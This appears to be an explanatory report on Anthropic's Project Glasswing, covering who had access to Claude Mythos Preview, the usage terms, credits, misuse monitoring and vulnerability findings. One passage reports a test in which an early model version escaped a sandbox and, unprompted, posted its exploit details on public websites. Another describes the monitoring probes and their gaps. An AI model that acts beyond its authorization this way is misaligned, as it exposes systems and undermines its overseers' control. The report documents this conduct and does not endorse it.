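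Investors responded well. CrowdStrike's stock rose 6.2%, its best day in more than six months, and Palo Alto Networks' stock rose nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. StockStory's *Why CrowdStrike (CRWD) Stock Is Up Today* (2026) put CrowdStrike's gain at 3.4% that afternoon, presumably because the article appeared before the market closed.

After the March leak, CrowdStrike's shares fell 7% and Palo Alto Networks' fell 6% in a single day, according to Webull. The model was at least as capable in April, but by then both companies were among the first to have it.

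The launch may not explain all of CrowdStrike's gain, because the company also announced that it would spend another $500 million buying back its own shares, which tends to push up the price. The buyback does not explain the gain at Palo Alto Networks.

### What the statements left out

The members did not disclose how many flaws they had found, how severe these were or how many they had fixed. They also left out the number of false alarms, which would have helped maintainers estimate how much of their time the model was likely to waste. Coordinated disclosure gave the members a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but publishing a total would have been much less risky. Palo Alto Networks published such figures in May.

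Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the silence. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the partners themselves had initially asked for these agreements. Anthropic later loosened them. The members did not mention the agreements in their launch posts and disclosed almost nothing else about their contracts. Gallagher noted that Anthropic decided who could use the model through Microsoft's cloud and that its access terms applied, but did not describe the terms.

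Amazon, Cisco, Google and Microsoft also did not mention in their launch posts that they had invested in Anthropic. Herzog did write that AWS was Anthropic's main cloud provider, but presented this as a reason AWS was qualified for the work.

Outsiders had little chance to check the claims. Julian Totzek-Hallhuber of Veracode, which sells software-testing tools, told Salmon that the results were impressive but hard to validate while only selected partners had access. The members said much more about how quickly AI could find flaws than about how quickly they could repair them. Totzek-Hallhuber also cited Veracode research in which organizations took more than five months on average to fix a vulnerability.

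## Who were the 40 or more other organizations?

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 organizations besides the founding members but never published their names. Company statements and press reports point to seven of them, with varying certainty: Cloudflare, Oracle, four large American banks and the National Security Agency. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software got access separately, apparently to other Claude models instead.

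### Why the counts differ

Anthropic's launch announcement listed "over 40 additional organizations," which means at least 41, or at least 52 with the eleven outside founders. Anthropic later rounded this down to "approximately 50 partners" in its May 22 update and "roughly 50 initial partners" on June 2.

Some journalists used 40 for the number of additional organizations, and others used it for the total. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that roughly 40 more organizations had access in addition to the big companies, which is close to what Anthropic wrote. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) put the whole group at around 40, of which Anthropic had announced 12, and S&P Global described 40 select companies with JPMorganChase as the only bank. Subtracting 12 from 40 gives 28 unnamed organizations, which is too low by at least 13.

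The group also kept changing after April 7. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026) reported on April 10 that some banks expected access within days. On April 16, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) described a gradual expansion. So either Anthropic's May figure leaves out organizations that joined later, or few joined.

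### What Anthropic published about its choice

The only criterion Anthropic published at launch was that the additional organizations "build or maintain critical software infrastructure." They could use the model to scan and secure their own systems and open-source ones. Anthropic did not define "critical," and the phrase could cover anything from a cloud company to the two or three people who maintain a widely used piece of code.

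In June, Anthropic wrote that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the initial group. The group presumably leaned towards software, cloud computing and finance, which fits the names that have become public. For most of the roughly 150 organizations it added that month, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not say whether it had used a similar estimate in April.

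Anthropic did not publish a list or say how it selected organizations or whom it turned down. Two months after the launch, Maxine Waters was still asking the banks what standards they had needed to meet. More organizations wanted access than received it. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that organizations spent those two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026) reported for Reuters that some banks without the model questioned whether JPMorganChase had received an advantage.

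### Cloudflare, Oracle and the banks

The evidence is best for Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects millions of internet applications. Anthropic's May update cited Cloudflare's results as an example of what partners had found. In *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), published on May 18, Cloudflare wrote that it had been invited "a few weeks ago," so the invitation may have come at the launch or later.

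Oracle is nearly as certain to have been one of these organizations. Singh had listed it among the companies missing from the founding coalition, but Oracle wrote that it had access to Mythos Preview. Its post is undated but announces monthly security patches starting in May 2026, so Oracle probably wrote it that spring. In its May update, Anthropic praised how quickly Oracle was fixing flaws but did not expressly call it a partner.

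In the same update, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview helped an unnamed bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an intruder took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank may have been JPMorganChase, but Anthropic called it "one of our Glasswing partner banks," so there was at least one other partner bank.

Two banks confirmed their access in April. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, told analysts on an earnings call, "We have the model." Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026) dates the call to April 13. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley said the same week that his bank was "permissioned" on Mythos Preview.

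The evidence for Bank of America and Citigroup comes from anonymous sources. One told Sims and colleagues that Bank of America had been part of Glasswing since the start, and another said Citigroup was using the model for internal tests. Bloomberg Law had already named both banks on April 10, although its reporters may have spoken to the same people.

Waters's letter says that these four banks and JPMorganChase had "indicated" that they had access, but it cites only the Reuters article for this, so it adds no independent evidence. Wells Fargo also received the letter, but Waters did not list it among the banks with access.

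Anthropic's head for the region said on April 16 that British banks would get the model within a week. A few days later, several senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Sims and colleagues that they knew of no European financial institution that had it.

### Government agencies

The most surprising name is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government. Two sources told Axios in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, and one said it was among the unnamed organizations. The Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to cut it off. They had fallen out because Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons.

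Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a claim that the agency was using it to attack other systems, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If the claim is right, at least one user was doing something very different from the defensive work Anthropic had announced.

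Other agencies were still trying to get access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on April 16 that the White House was discussing use of the model within the federal government. Five days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have it. CISA helps protect American infrastructure from hackers, so it would seem an obvious candidate. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, and Axios could not tell whether turmoil inside the agency had slowed its efforts to get access, so its lack of access is not evidence that Anthropic refused it.

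### Testers and later arrivals

Some organizations had access to the model but may not have belonged to the April group. In its May update, Anthropic separated its partners from "external testers" and listed three organizations as testers: the British AI Security Institute, Mozilla and XBOW, a company that makes automated security tests. The distinction may not have meant much for Mozilla, which used the model to fix flaws in its own browser, as a partner would. Anthropic did not say whether its figure of 50 included testers.

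Several security companies announced only later that they had joined. Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) appeared on June 3, the day after Anthropic announced the project's expansion. The server maker Oxide followed on July 28 (Spring, 2026, *Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing*).

Tanium, which sells software for managing large numbers of computers, announced its participation in September, in the German press release *Tanium beteiligt sich an Project Glasswing von Anthropic* (2026). Its *Glasswing* page describes tests of Mythos on the company's own code but gives no joining date, so readers could easily mistake Tanium for an April member. Tenable, another security company, wrote that it would work with Mythos Preview, which suggests that it joined fairly early, though the date is unclear. Any of these companies could have had access for some time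 before announcing it, but there is no evidence that they did.

| Organization | Source | Date of the evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Anthropic; Cloudflare | May 18 and 22 | Confirmed partner, probably since April |
| Oracle | Oracle; Anthropic | Spring; May 22 | Confirmed access, starting date unknown |
| Unnamed partner bank | Anthropic | May 22 | Confirmed partner, possibly JPMorganChase |
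| Goldman Sachs | Bloomberg Government; Sims and colleagues | April 13 | Access confirmed by its chief executive |
| Morgan Stanley | Sims and colleagues | Mid-April | Access confirmed by its chief executive |
| Bank of America | Bloomberg Law; Sims and colleagues | April 10 and 21 | Anonymous sources; one says since the start |
| Citigroup | Bloomberg Law; Sims and colleagues | April 10 and 21 | Anonymous sources |
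| National Security Agency | Axios | April 19 | Anonymous sources |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Commerce Department) | Axios | April 21 | Reportedly a tester |
| AI Security Institute, Mozilla, XBOW | Anthropic | May 22 | External testers |
| TrendAI | Trend Micro | June 3 | Announced after the June expansion |
| Oxide | Spring | July 28 | Joined in July |
| Tanium | *Tanium beteiligt sich an Project Glasswing von Anthropic* | September | No evidence of access in April |
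| Tenable | Tenable | Undated | Joining date unknown |

Even if Cloudflare, Oracle, the four banks and the NSA all had access from the first day, at least 34 of the additional organizations remain unidentified.

### How their position differed from the founders'

Both groups could use Mythos Preview and draw on the usage credits Anthropic had promised. There is no sign that the larger group got a weaker version. The model Cloudflare received did not have the additional safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

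The founders mainly got publicity. Anthropic named all of them and printed endorsements from most, so customers and investors knew at once that they had the model. It never explained why it left the other organizations unnamed. Some may have preferred to stay unnamed, and the NSA had an obvious reason to. But at least some were free to disclose their access, since two bank chiefs told analysts about their banks' access within two weeks of the launch.

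The founders may also have had access to the model for longer. Many partners had been using it for several weeks before April 7, while some of the banks were still waiting for it on April 10.

It is less clear whether the groups shared information on equal terms. At launch, Anthropic wrote that "partners" would share what they learned with each other as far as they were able, but it called the larger group "additional participants." By June it was calling all of them partners and wrote that each had shared information with others in the first weeks.

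### The route for open-source maintainers

When Anthropic referred maintainers "interested in access" to Claude for Open Source, many readers must have taken this to mean access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* offers successful applicants six free months of Claude Ultra, a subscription for individuals. An earlier version offered Claude Max 20x, then the highest consumer tier, according to Dataconomy. Neither the terms nor the application page mentions Mythos Preview, so the subscription almost certainly covers only Anthropic's public models. Anthropic may have used the applications to choose a few maintainers for Mythos Preview, but there is no public evidence of this.

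The program is much larger than Glasswing, with room for 10,000 people. Maintainers can qualify in several ways, for example if their packages have 200,000 downloads a month or if other projects have accepted 100 of their contributions in the past year. Those who meet none of the thresholds can still apply by arguing that a lot of other software depends on their work. Only individuals can apply, and they need a GitHub account that is at least two years old.

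Anthropic decides on applications at its own discretion, contacts only the applicants it accepts and allows no appeal. Successful applicants also agree that Anthropic may name them publicly, a condition that apparently did not apply to the organizations in the April group.

Generally available models are still useful for this work. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many of them could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting them.

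Some maintainers did get an offer of Mythos Preview itself through the Linux Foundation, which assigned the work to Alpha-Omega, its project for funding open-source security. Alpha-Omega has an annual budget of more than $7 million. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, describes the process in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Curl, a data transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations, would meet almost any definition of critical software.

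Alpha-Omega offered Stenberg access, and he signed a contract. For weeks afterward, he heard only that there had been a "hiccup." He never used the model himself, but someone who already had it eventually offered to scan curl for him, and he received the report on May 6.

Stenberg didn't much mind, because he had no time to experiment with the model and mainly wanted the results. Other busy volunteers may also find a good report more useful than access. But a maintainer who depends on someone else's scan cannot ask the model follow-up questions or run it again after changing the code, and Stenberg hoped for repeated scans. This is only one case, and other maintainers may have gotten direct access. In June Anthropic still listed maintainers of critical open-source software among the groups it wanted to prioritize in future expansions.

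## What could members do with the model, and who paid?

Members could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to cover much of this work and set a price for later use. Anthropic never published its contracts with members, so outsiders know the terms only from its announcement, the system card, the cloud providers' documentation and press reports.

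Anthropic said founding members would look for flaws in their "foundational systems," a term it did not define. The additional organizations could scan "first-party and open-source systems," where first-party means an organization's own. Platformer reported that members would scan and patch both kinds, so the difference in wording probably had no practical effect.

Anthropic expected the work to focus on four tasks:

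- **Local vulnerability detection.** Anthropic did not explain "local," but it most likely means searching through code that a member has on its own computers, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD.
- **Black box testing of binaries.** A binary is a program in the compiled form that a computer runs, and a black box tester looks for flaws in it without seeing the source code.
- **Securing endpoints.** Endpoints are the laptops, phones, servers and other devices on a network, and securing them means finding and closing the gaps an intruder could use.
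- **Penetration testing.** This means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

These were examples, and members also used the model for other kinds of defense. One bank used it to help stop a fraudulent transfer, which did not involve looking for flaws in code.

It is less clear whether members could test someone else's closed-source software. A bank runs many programs bought from suppliers, usually as binaries, and black box testing is the obvious way to examine them. But a company may also test its own binaries this way, to see what an attacker would see. Anthropic did not say whether a member needed the supplier's permission.

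### Four ways to reach the model

Members could connect their programs to the model through Anthropic's own Claude API or through one of three cloud services that offer models from several developers: Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. An organization that already kept its code with one of these cloud providers could use the model there under familiar security arrangements.

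Ordinary customers could not sign up on any of them. AWS had its account staff contact the organizations on its approved list, and at first offered the model only from its data centers in Northern Virginia. It gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people. AWS's criteria are more specific than the one Anthropic published, but applicants still could not check whether they qualified.

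AWS also gave early access to selected customers. It did not say who selected them, but Anthropic probably did, since Microsoft had written that Anthropic decided who could use the model through Microsoft's cloud.

Members had good reason to care how these services handled their data, because their requests could contain secret source code and the answers could describe unfixed flaws. In its launch post, AWS offered encryption with customer-controlled keys, isolation on a private network and detailed logs. Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026), the model's page in the Foundry catalog, promised that data would be stored only in the United States, though it could also be processed in Europe, Asia and Australia. By default, Anthropic would not train its models on what customers sent or received.

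### Sharing and confidentiality

Anthropic wrote that members would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able." This duty is weak because Anthropic set no minimum or schedule, and a member could hold something back if a flaw was still unfixed, a customer's contract forbade disclosure or the member's lawyers objected.

The contracts also contained the confidentiality rules that partners had asked for. An Anthropic spokesperson says in The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), a Reuters report, that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA," or nondisclosure agreement, but that the agreements partners signed included confidentiality protections. A member that wanted to warn another company would have faced much the same restrictions with or without a separate NDA.

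According to Quartz (2026), the partners wanted these protections because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and publicizing their involvement. Both worries are reasonable, because a list of a company's unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

Reports differ on who members could share findings with. Quartz describes a rule that kept findings inside the program, while The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes findings as staying within the organization that made them. Quartz's version fits better with Anthropic's plan for members to learn from each other. Neither account can be complete, because a member that found a flaw in open-source software had to tell the maintainers before they could repair it.

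In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their participation and share findings, tools and code as they saw fit. According to The Next Web, recipients could include other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, provided that partners followed responsible disclosure norms. The heads of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had already talked about their access in April, so either the earlier rules had exceptions or the two banks had permission.

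### What did "defensive-only" mean?

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that its terms restricted the model's use to cybersecurity and that partners received it for defensive purposes only. Members therefore could not use it for other work, however harmless, such as building an online shop or analyzing sales figures.

The cloud providers described the limit more loosely. Microsoft and AWS's model page both said access was "prioritized for defensive cybersecurity use cases," which would allow other uses at a lower priority. Microsoft also listed general programming and long-running independent work among the model's key uses. Both pages are partly advertising and probably describe what the model was good at, since the contract set what a member could do with it. But an employee who had read only the catalog page could easily have misunderstood the rule.

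The harder problem is that defenders use the same techniques as attackers. Penetration testers and thieves both look for a way into a network, build or borrow an exploit, and move from one machine to the next. Two people could send the model identical requests to break into a payroll server and copy one file as proof. One might work for the company that owns the server and have written permission, while the other has stolen a password and wants the salary records.

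Exploits pose the same problem. A developer who receives a report of a possible flaw may not know whether it is dangerous, and a working exploit proves that it is. But the exploit would also be the most useful thing an attacker could steal from that developer. A rule against attack techniques would have prohibited penetration testing, which Anthropic expressly expected members to do.

So the limit depended on what the user wanted to achieve and whether the system's owner had agreed. Requests don't reliably show either, so Anthropic checked the customers instead and gave the model only to what it called carefully vetted partners. It did not publish how it vetted them. This approach is sensible with about 50 customers, but it offers little protection against a dishonest employee or a stolen account at a trusted organization.

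If the National Security Agency used the model to attack other systems, as reported, it either had different terms from everyone else or broke the terms it had. Anthropic has not published anything that shows which.

The model itself might also go beyond what a system's owner has authorized. An owner usually agrees to a test of certain machines, and breaking into any others is unauthorized even if the tester means well. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a closed-off computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both and then, unasked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites.

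Anthropic wrote that all the severe incidents of this kind involved early versions, some of which it had shared with outside pilot users. The final version behaved better, but the Foundry page still recommended "significantly increased caution" wherever the model could gain access to important systems without close human supervision. A penetration test can easily give the model such access, so defensive use required operators to be careful as well as honest.

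### What did Anthropic block, monitor and log?

Anthropic monitored members' cybersecurity requests but did not block them. It used *probes*, small classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The probes covered three categories, and Anthropic planned to treat two of them more strictly in models for the general public.

| Category | Anthropic's example | Glasswing members in April | Plan for strong public models |
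|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use, which is very rarely harmless | Developing a computer worm | Monitoring only | Block |
| High-risk dual use, which is sometimes harmless but could cause significant harm | Developing an exploit | Monitoring only | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use, which is often harmless | Detecting vulnerabilities | Monitoring only | No plan to block announced |

If a member had asked the model to write a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, no separate filter would have automatically blocked the request, even though defenders seldom need to write one. The model itself might have refused, because Anthropic trains its models to turn down some harmful requests.

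Anthropic's reason was that trusted defenders should be able to use the model fully. A filter could not have distinguished between the two payroll requests.

Members had unusual freedom in security work, but filters applied to other subjects. Anthropic used real-time classifiers against requests that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and exempted only users it had approved. Its general Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses of all its models, also remained in force.

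Anthropic wrote that monitoring would enable a "rapid response to cyber misuse," but did not explain what happened after a probe flagged something. It did not say who reviewed the flags, how quickly they did so or what would make a member lose access. It also did not say whether the probes worked the same way on all four platforms.

Logs matter because a patient attacker can split a job into many small requests that each look innocent. Anthropic's *Covered Models* later gave this as the reason for keeping all requests and answers for at least 30 days when customers use certain powerful models. But its list of those models starts with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic added on June 9, and does not include Mythos Preview.

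The cloud providers' documentation is consistent with this. AWS states that its data retention did not change for Claude models released before Fable 5, and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* does not list Mythos Preview among the models whose traffic AWS stores. Google Cloud offers 30-day logs of requests to Claude models and their responses, but customers switch this feature on themselves to monitor their own users for misuse.

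The published rules therefore contain no general requirement to keep records of how members used Mythos Preview. Individual contracts may have required it, and many members surely kept their own logs, but those logs help an outside investigator only if the members share them.

Anthropic may have had a good reason for asking less in April. A central store of members' requests and answers would have held descriptions of unrepaired flaws in some of the world's most important software, and anyone who broke into it could have exploited those flaws before they were fixed. The June rule creates some of this risk but improves the chance of noticing misuse.

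To enforce the rules on Bedrock, AWS can use automated tools to look for violations of its own terms or the model developer's, ask a customer to explain itself, and suspend a customer that breaks the terms or does not answer. These general rules come from documentation current in November, and AWS may have had a separate arrangement for Mythos Preview in the spring.

### Unauthorized access in April

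A small group of outsiders gained access to the model on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group met in a private online forum, and Bloomberg first reported the group's access two weeks later, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

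A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence at that point that its own systems were affected.

No attack is known to have followed, but the case exposed a weakness in the arrangement. Anthropic had lifted the blocks on security work because only vetted organizations would have the model, yet people it had never vetted reportedly used it for two weeks. If they did avoid hacking, the probes would have had little to flag, but another group might have used the model for hacking.

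### Which contract terms are not public?

Anyone can read Anthropic's Usage Policy and its Commercial Terms of Service, which Microsoft says govern use of the model through Foundry. The agreements written for Glasswing are not public.

The following terms in particular remain unknown:

- how the contracts defined "defensive," and what proof of authorization a member needed before a penetration test
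- whether members could test suppliers' products or work on their customers' systems
- which employees and contractors could use the model
- how much Anthropic could see of a member's requests and findings
- how soon a member had to report a flaw in someone else's software
- who was liable if a test damaged a system
- what penalty a member faced for breaking the rules
- how long access would last

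CrowdStrike could not use Mythos Preview in its QuiltWorks service, which suggests that members were not automatically allowed to build the model into what they sold. But the ban may have come from a separate decision about QuiltWorks.

The missing definition of "defensive" matters most. Critics can't easily show that a member broke an unpublished rule, and a member accused of misuse can't publicly cite a clause that allowed its work. The confidentiality that members asked for may also explain why the contracts are private, but Anthropic could have published a standard version without exposing any member's security flaws.

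### What were the credits worth?

Anthropic described its contribution in credits as "up to $100M" in one passage and as a commitment of $100 million elsewhere. The first wording is safer because credits cost Anthropic nothing until someone uses them. The credits were meant to cover substantial use of the model during the initial period, which Anthropic called the research preview. Afterward, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Input is what the model reads, and output is what it writes, usually including its reasoning as well as its final answer.

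Take a job in which the model reads 10 million tokens of code and writes 1 million tokens of analysis:

- Input: 10 × $25 = $250
- Output: 1 × $125 = $125
- Total: $375

At these prices, $100 million would pay for about 267,000 such jobs.

Ten million tokens of input may contain fewer than 10 million tokens of different code. Mythos Preview could take in up to 1 million tokens at once, and a model working through a large program often reads the same files repeatedly, with each reading counted as input. A member could therefore spend a good deal on a program of modest size, although AWS's model page lists prompt caching, which usually makes repeated text cheaper.

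The OpenBSD search, which cost less than $20,000, is a more realistic comparison. The credits would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size if Anthropic calculated both figures at the same prices. That is a lot for about 50 organizations, even though some own far more code than OpenBSD does.

Anthropic did not publish any allocation among the partners. An even split among 50 would have given each one $2 million, enough for about 5,300 of the $375 jobs or 100 searches like the one on OpenBSD. That would have made little sense, because Microsoft could use up $2 million quickly, while a small open-source team would struggle to read all the reports that amount would produce.

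Anthropic also did not say what would happen to a member that used up its credits early, or when the research preview would end. AWS's model page lists April 7, 2027 as the earliest date AWS might retire the model, but free use could have ended long before then.

It is also unclear whether members could spend the credits on all four platforms. Microsoft warned customers that they could not apply Azure credits to Claude models and that it would charge their credit cards instead. But Azure credits come from Microsoft, so we can't infer from this warning how it treated credits from Anthropic.

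### List price and actual cost

The credits were worth $100 million at list price. Anthropic's own expense was the computing power needed to run the model, and it did not publish that figure. To illustrate, if running the model had cost 40% of the list price and members had used every credit, Anthropic would have spent $40 million.

The $100 million figure depends heavily on Anthropic's list prices, which are lower for a later model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that more capable model starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the $375 job would cost $120, and all 267,000 jobs would cost about $32 million. The lower price doesn't show what Mythos Preview cost to run in April, because Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to run its models, accepted a smaller profit or responded to competitors.

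The free credits could also have cost Anthropic more than its computing bill. If it had no spare capacity, it could not sell the computing time that members used for free. But free credits are a common way to win customers. Members that built their security work around the model would have had a reason to keep using it after the credits ran out, and Anthropic had already told them the price.

Usage credits could pay for the model's search and a first draft of a patch, but members themselves paid the people who checked the findings, tested the repairs and delivered them to customers. These staff costs grow with the number of flaws the model finds, so a member with more credits could end up spending more on staff.

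### The donations

The $4 million in donations was meant to help open-source maintainers respond to the changes that models like Mythos Preview would bring, and the recipients could spend it as they needed. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It did not say how Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would divide their share.

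The donations equal only 4% of the maximum value of the credits, but the two sums are hard to compare because a foundation can use a donation to hire someone who checks reports and writes patches, and usage credits can't pay anyone's wages. Alpha-Omega's annual budget is a little over $7 million, so even half of the $2.5 million would have been a substantial addition.

The $4 million was still small compared with the work Anthropic expected to create. If an experienced security engineer costs $200,000 a year, it would pay for 20 engineers for a year. Apache alone hosts hundreds of projects, and Anthropic believed in April that it already had reports of thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

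## What did members find, and did Anthropic report it as promised?

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised to report publicly within 90 days, by July 6, 2026, and said it would list fixes and make recommendations. It published a first update on May 22, 45 days after the launch, with a dashboard of totals and a public ledger of individual flaws. On June 2, it repeated the main figure from May in a post about the project's expansion. These two posts and the ledger made up most of the information available to the public at the deadline.

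The recommendations in Anthropic's May update met the promise unevenly. Anthropic advised software developers to release security fixes faster and make updates easy to install, and advised companies to spend less time testing patches before installing them. It also recommended safer default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logs, which all help even when a patch arrives late. Anthropic acknowledged that none of this was new. The tools it offered were probably more useful to experienced teams. Security teams at qualifying customers could request the instructions members had written for the model, and software that maps a program's code, runs several copies of Claude over it and sorts the results.

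Anthropic did worse at reporting fixes. In May it gave patch totals for open-source software but none for the members' own products. At the deadline, the ledger still listed only 27 fixed flaws. Fuller figures on members came on October 6, three months after the deadline.

Anthropic's numbers come from two separate efforts, and much of the later confusion comes from mixing them. Members searched mainly their own code and kept most of the details private. Anthropic scanned open-source software and reported what it found to the maintainers. The members' searches produced far more findings, but outsiders can check only those from Anthropic's scan.

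### Flaws in members' own code

By May 22, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and the partners together had found more than 10,000. The opening of the May update credits this total to Anthropic and its partners, but a later passage credits it to the partners alone and counts the open-source findings separately. The later passage is more detailed and probably correct. A total of 10,000 vulnerabilities across about 50 partners would average 200 each, which fits "hundreds."

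Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 bugs a person had checked. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic broke down results only for Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do, but the update gives no rate.

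The best-documented result came from Mozilla, one of the external testers. While testing Mythos Preview, it found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed them, so its developers evidently thought they were worth the work. The comparison with Firefox 148 is less certain, because Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

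Other outside testers measured the model's skill without adding to the count of flaws. The British AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

Among the founding members, Palo Alto Networks had the most concrete result in the May update, with more than five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. Microsoft said the number of new patches would "continue trending larger for some time." Cisco published the Foundry Security Spec, which describes how to build a system like the one Cisco uses to evaluate its own software.

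A count of patches is better evidence than a count of findings, because a patch means someone thought the flaw was worth fixing. But a patch doesn't show which tool found the flaw. Palo Alto Networks had also been testing OpenAI's models, and both companies were fixing flaws long before Glasswing. Still, these figures are clearly better than the launch statements, which had hardly any numbers.

Anthropic next released figures for members in October, when it announced the expanded Cyber Verification Program. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), which quotes the announcement, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's open-source scanning added 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 "of these verified vulnerabilities" had so far received a critical or high rating. It is unclear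 whether that count includes the open-source findings, but they are too few to make much difference.

The total number of severe flaws a little more than tripled, from the 10,000 reported in May to 33,000, while Anthropic added about 150 organizations. The later total of 129,000 includes less severe flaws, so it isn't comparable with the May figure. About a quarter of the 129,000 were severe, compared with a fifth of Cloudflare's findings.

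The October figures come from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic called them a likely undercount and expected the "true impact to be at least five times higher." For the 129,000 flaws that partners reported, that would mean at least 645,000. This guess depends on how similar the partners that didn't answer are to those that did. Companies with a lot to report may have been more willing to respond, and a company like Microsoft has far more code to search than a regional utility. The 129,000 deserves much more confidence than the multiple because it is a reported count.

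Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, Todd reported in the SecureWorld news article *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. This is the most serious gap in the record, since the project's purpose was to get flaws repaired. Partners may have had a legitimate reason to leave the question blank, because a company that discloses both the number of flaws found and the number fixed also reveals to attackers how many are still open.

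Some indirect evidence suggests that members repaired their code faster than open-source maintainers did. In the first three weeks after Anthropic opened Claude Security to business customers, those customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to help patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed this pace to the businesses fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The same would be true of most Glasswing members, although they were looking for more complicated flaws in larger systems.

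### The open-source scan, step by step

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, including many that its own systems depend on. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, and by May 22 maintainers had patched 75 of the severe ones. Most of the 23,019 had not yet reached a maintainer, though some critics compare the two numbers as if the model had been wrong about the unpatched flaws.

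| Step | Number by May 22 | Why the number fell |
|---|---|---|
| The model reported a possible flaw | 23,019 | |
| The model rated it high or critical | 6,202 | The model rated the other 16,817 medium or low |
| A person checked it | 1,752 | The other 4,450 were waiting for a reviewer |
| The reviewer agreed that it was real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) | Reviewers rejected 165 |
| The reviewer agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) | Reviewers gave 493 real flaws a lower rating |
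| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 | Anthropic was still preparing to report another 827 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 | The other 455 had no patch, or none that Anthropic had noticed |

Checking is slow because a reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity and find out whether a fix already exists. Someone then writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a small part.

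Reviewers rejected fewer than one in ten of the reported flaws they checked, which is a good result for an automated search. The model was much less reliable at judging severity, since nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than it had estimated. Anthropic calculated that if the unchecked reports were confirmed as severe at the same rate as the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities (62.4% of 6,202). If the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the true number is lower.

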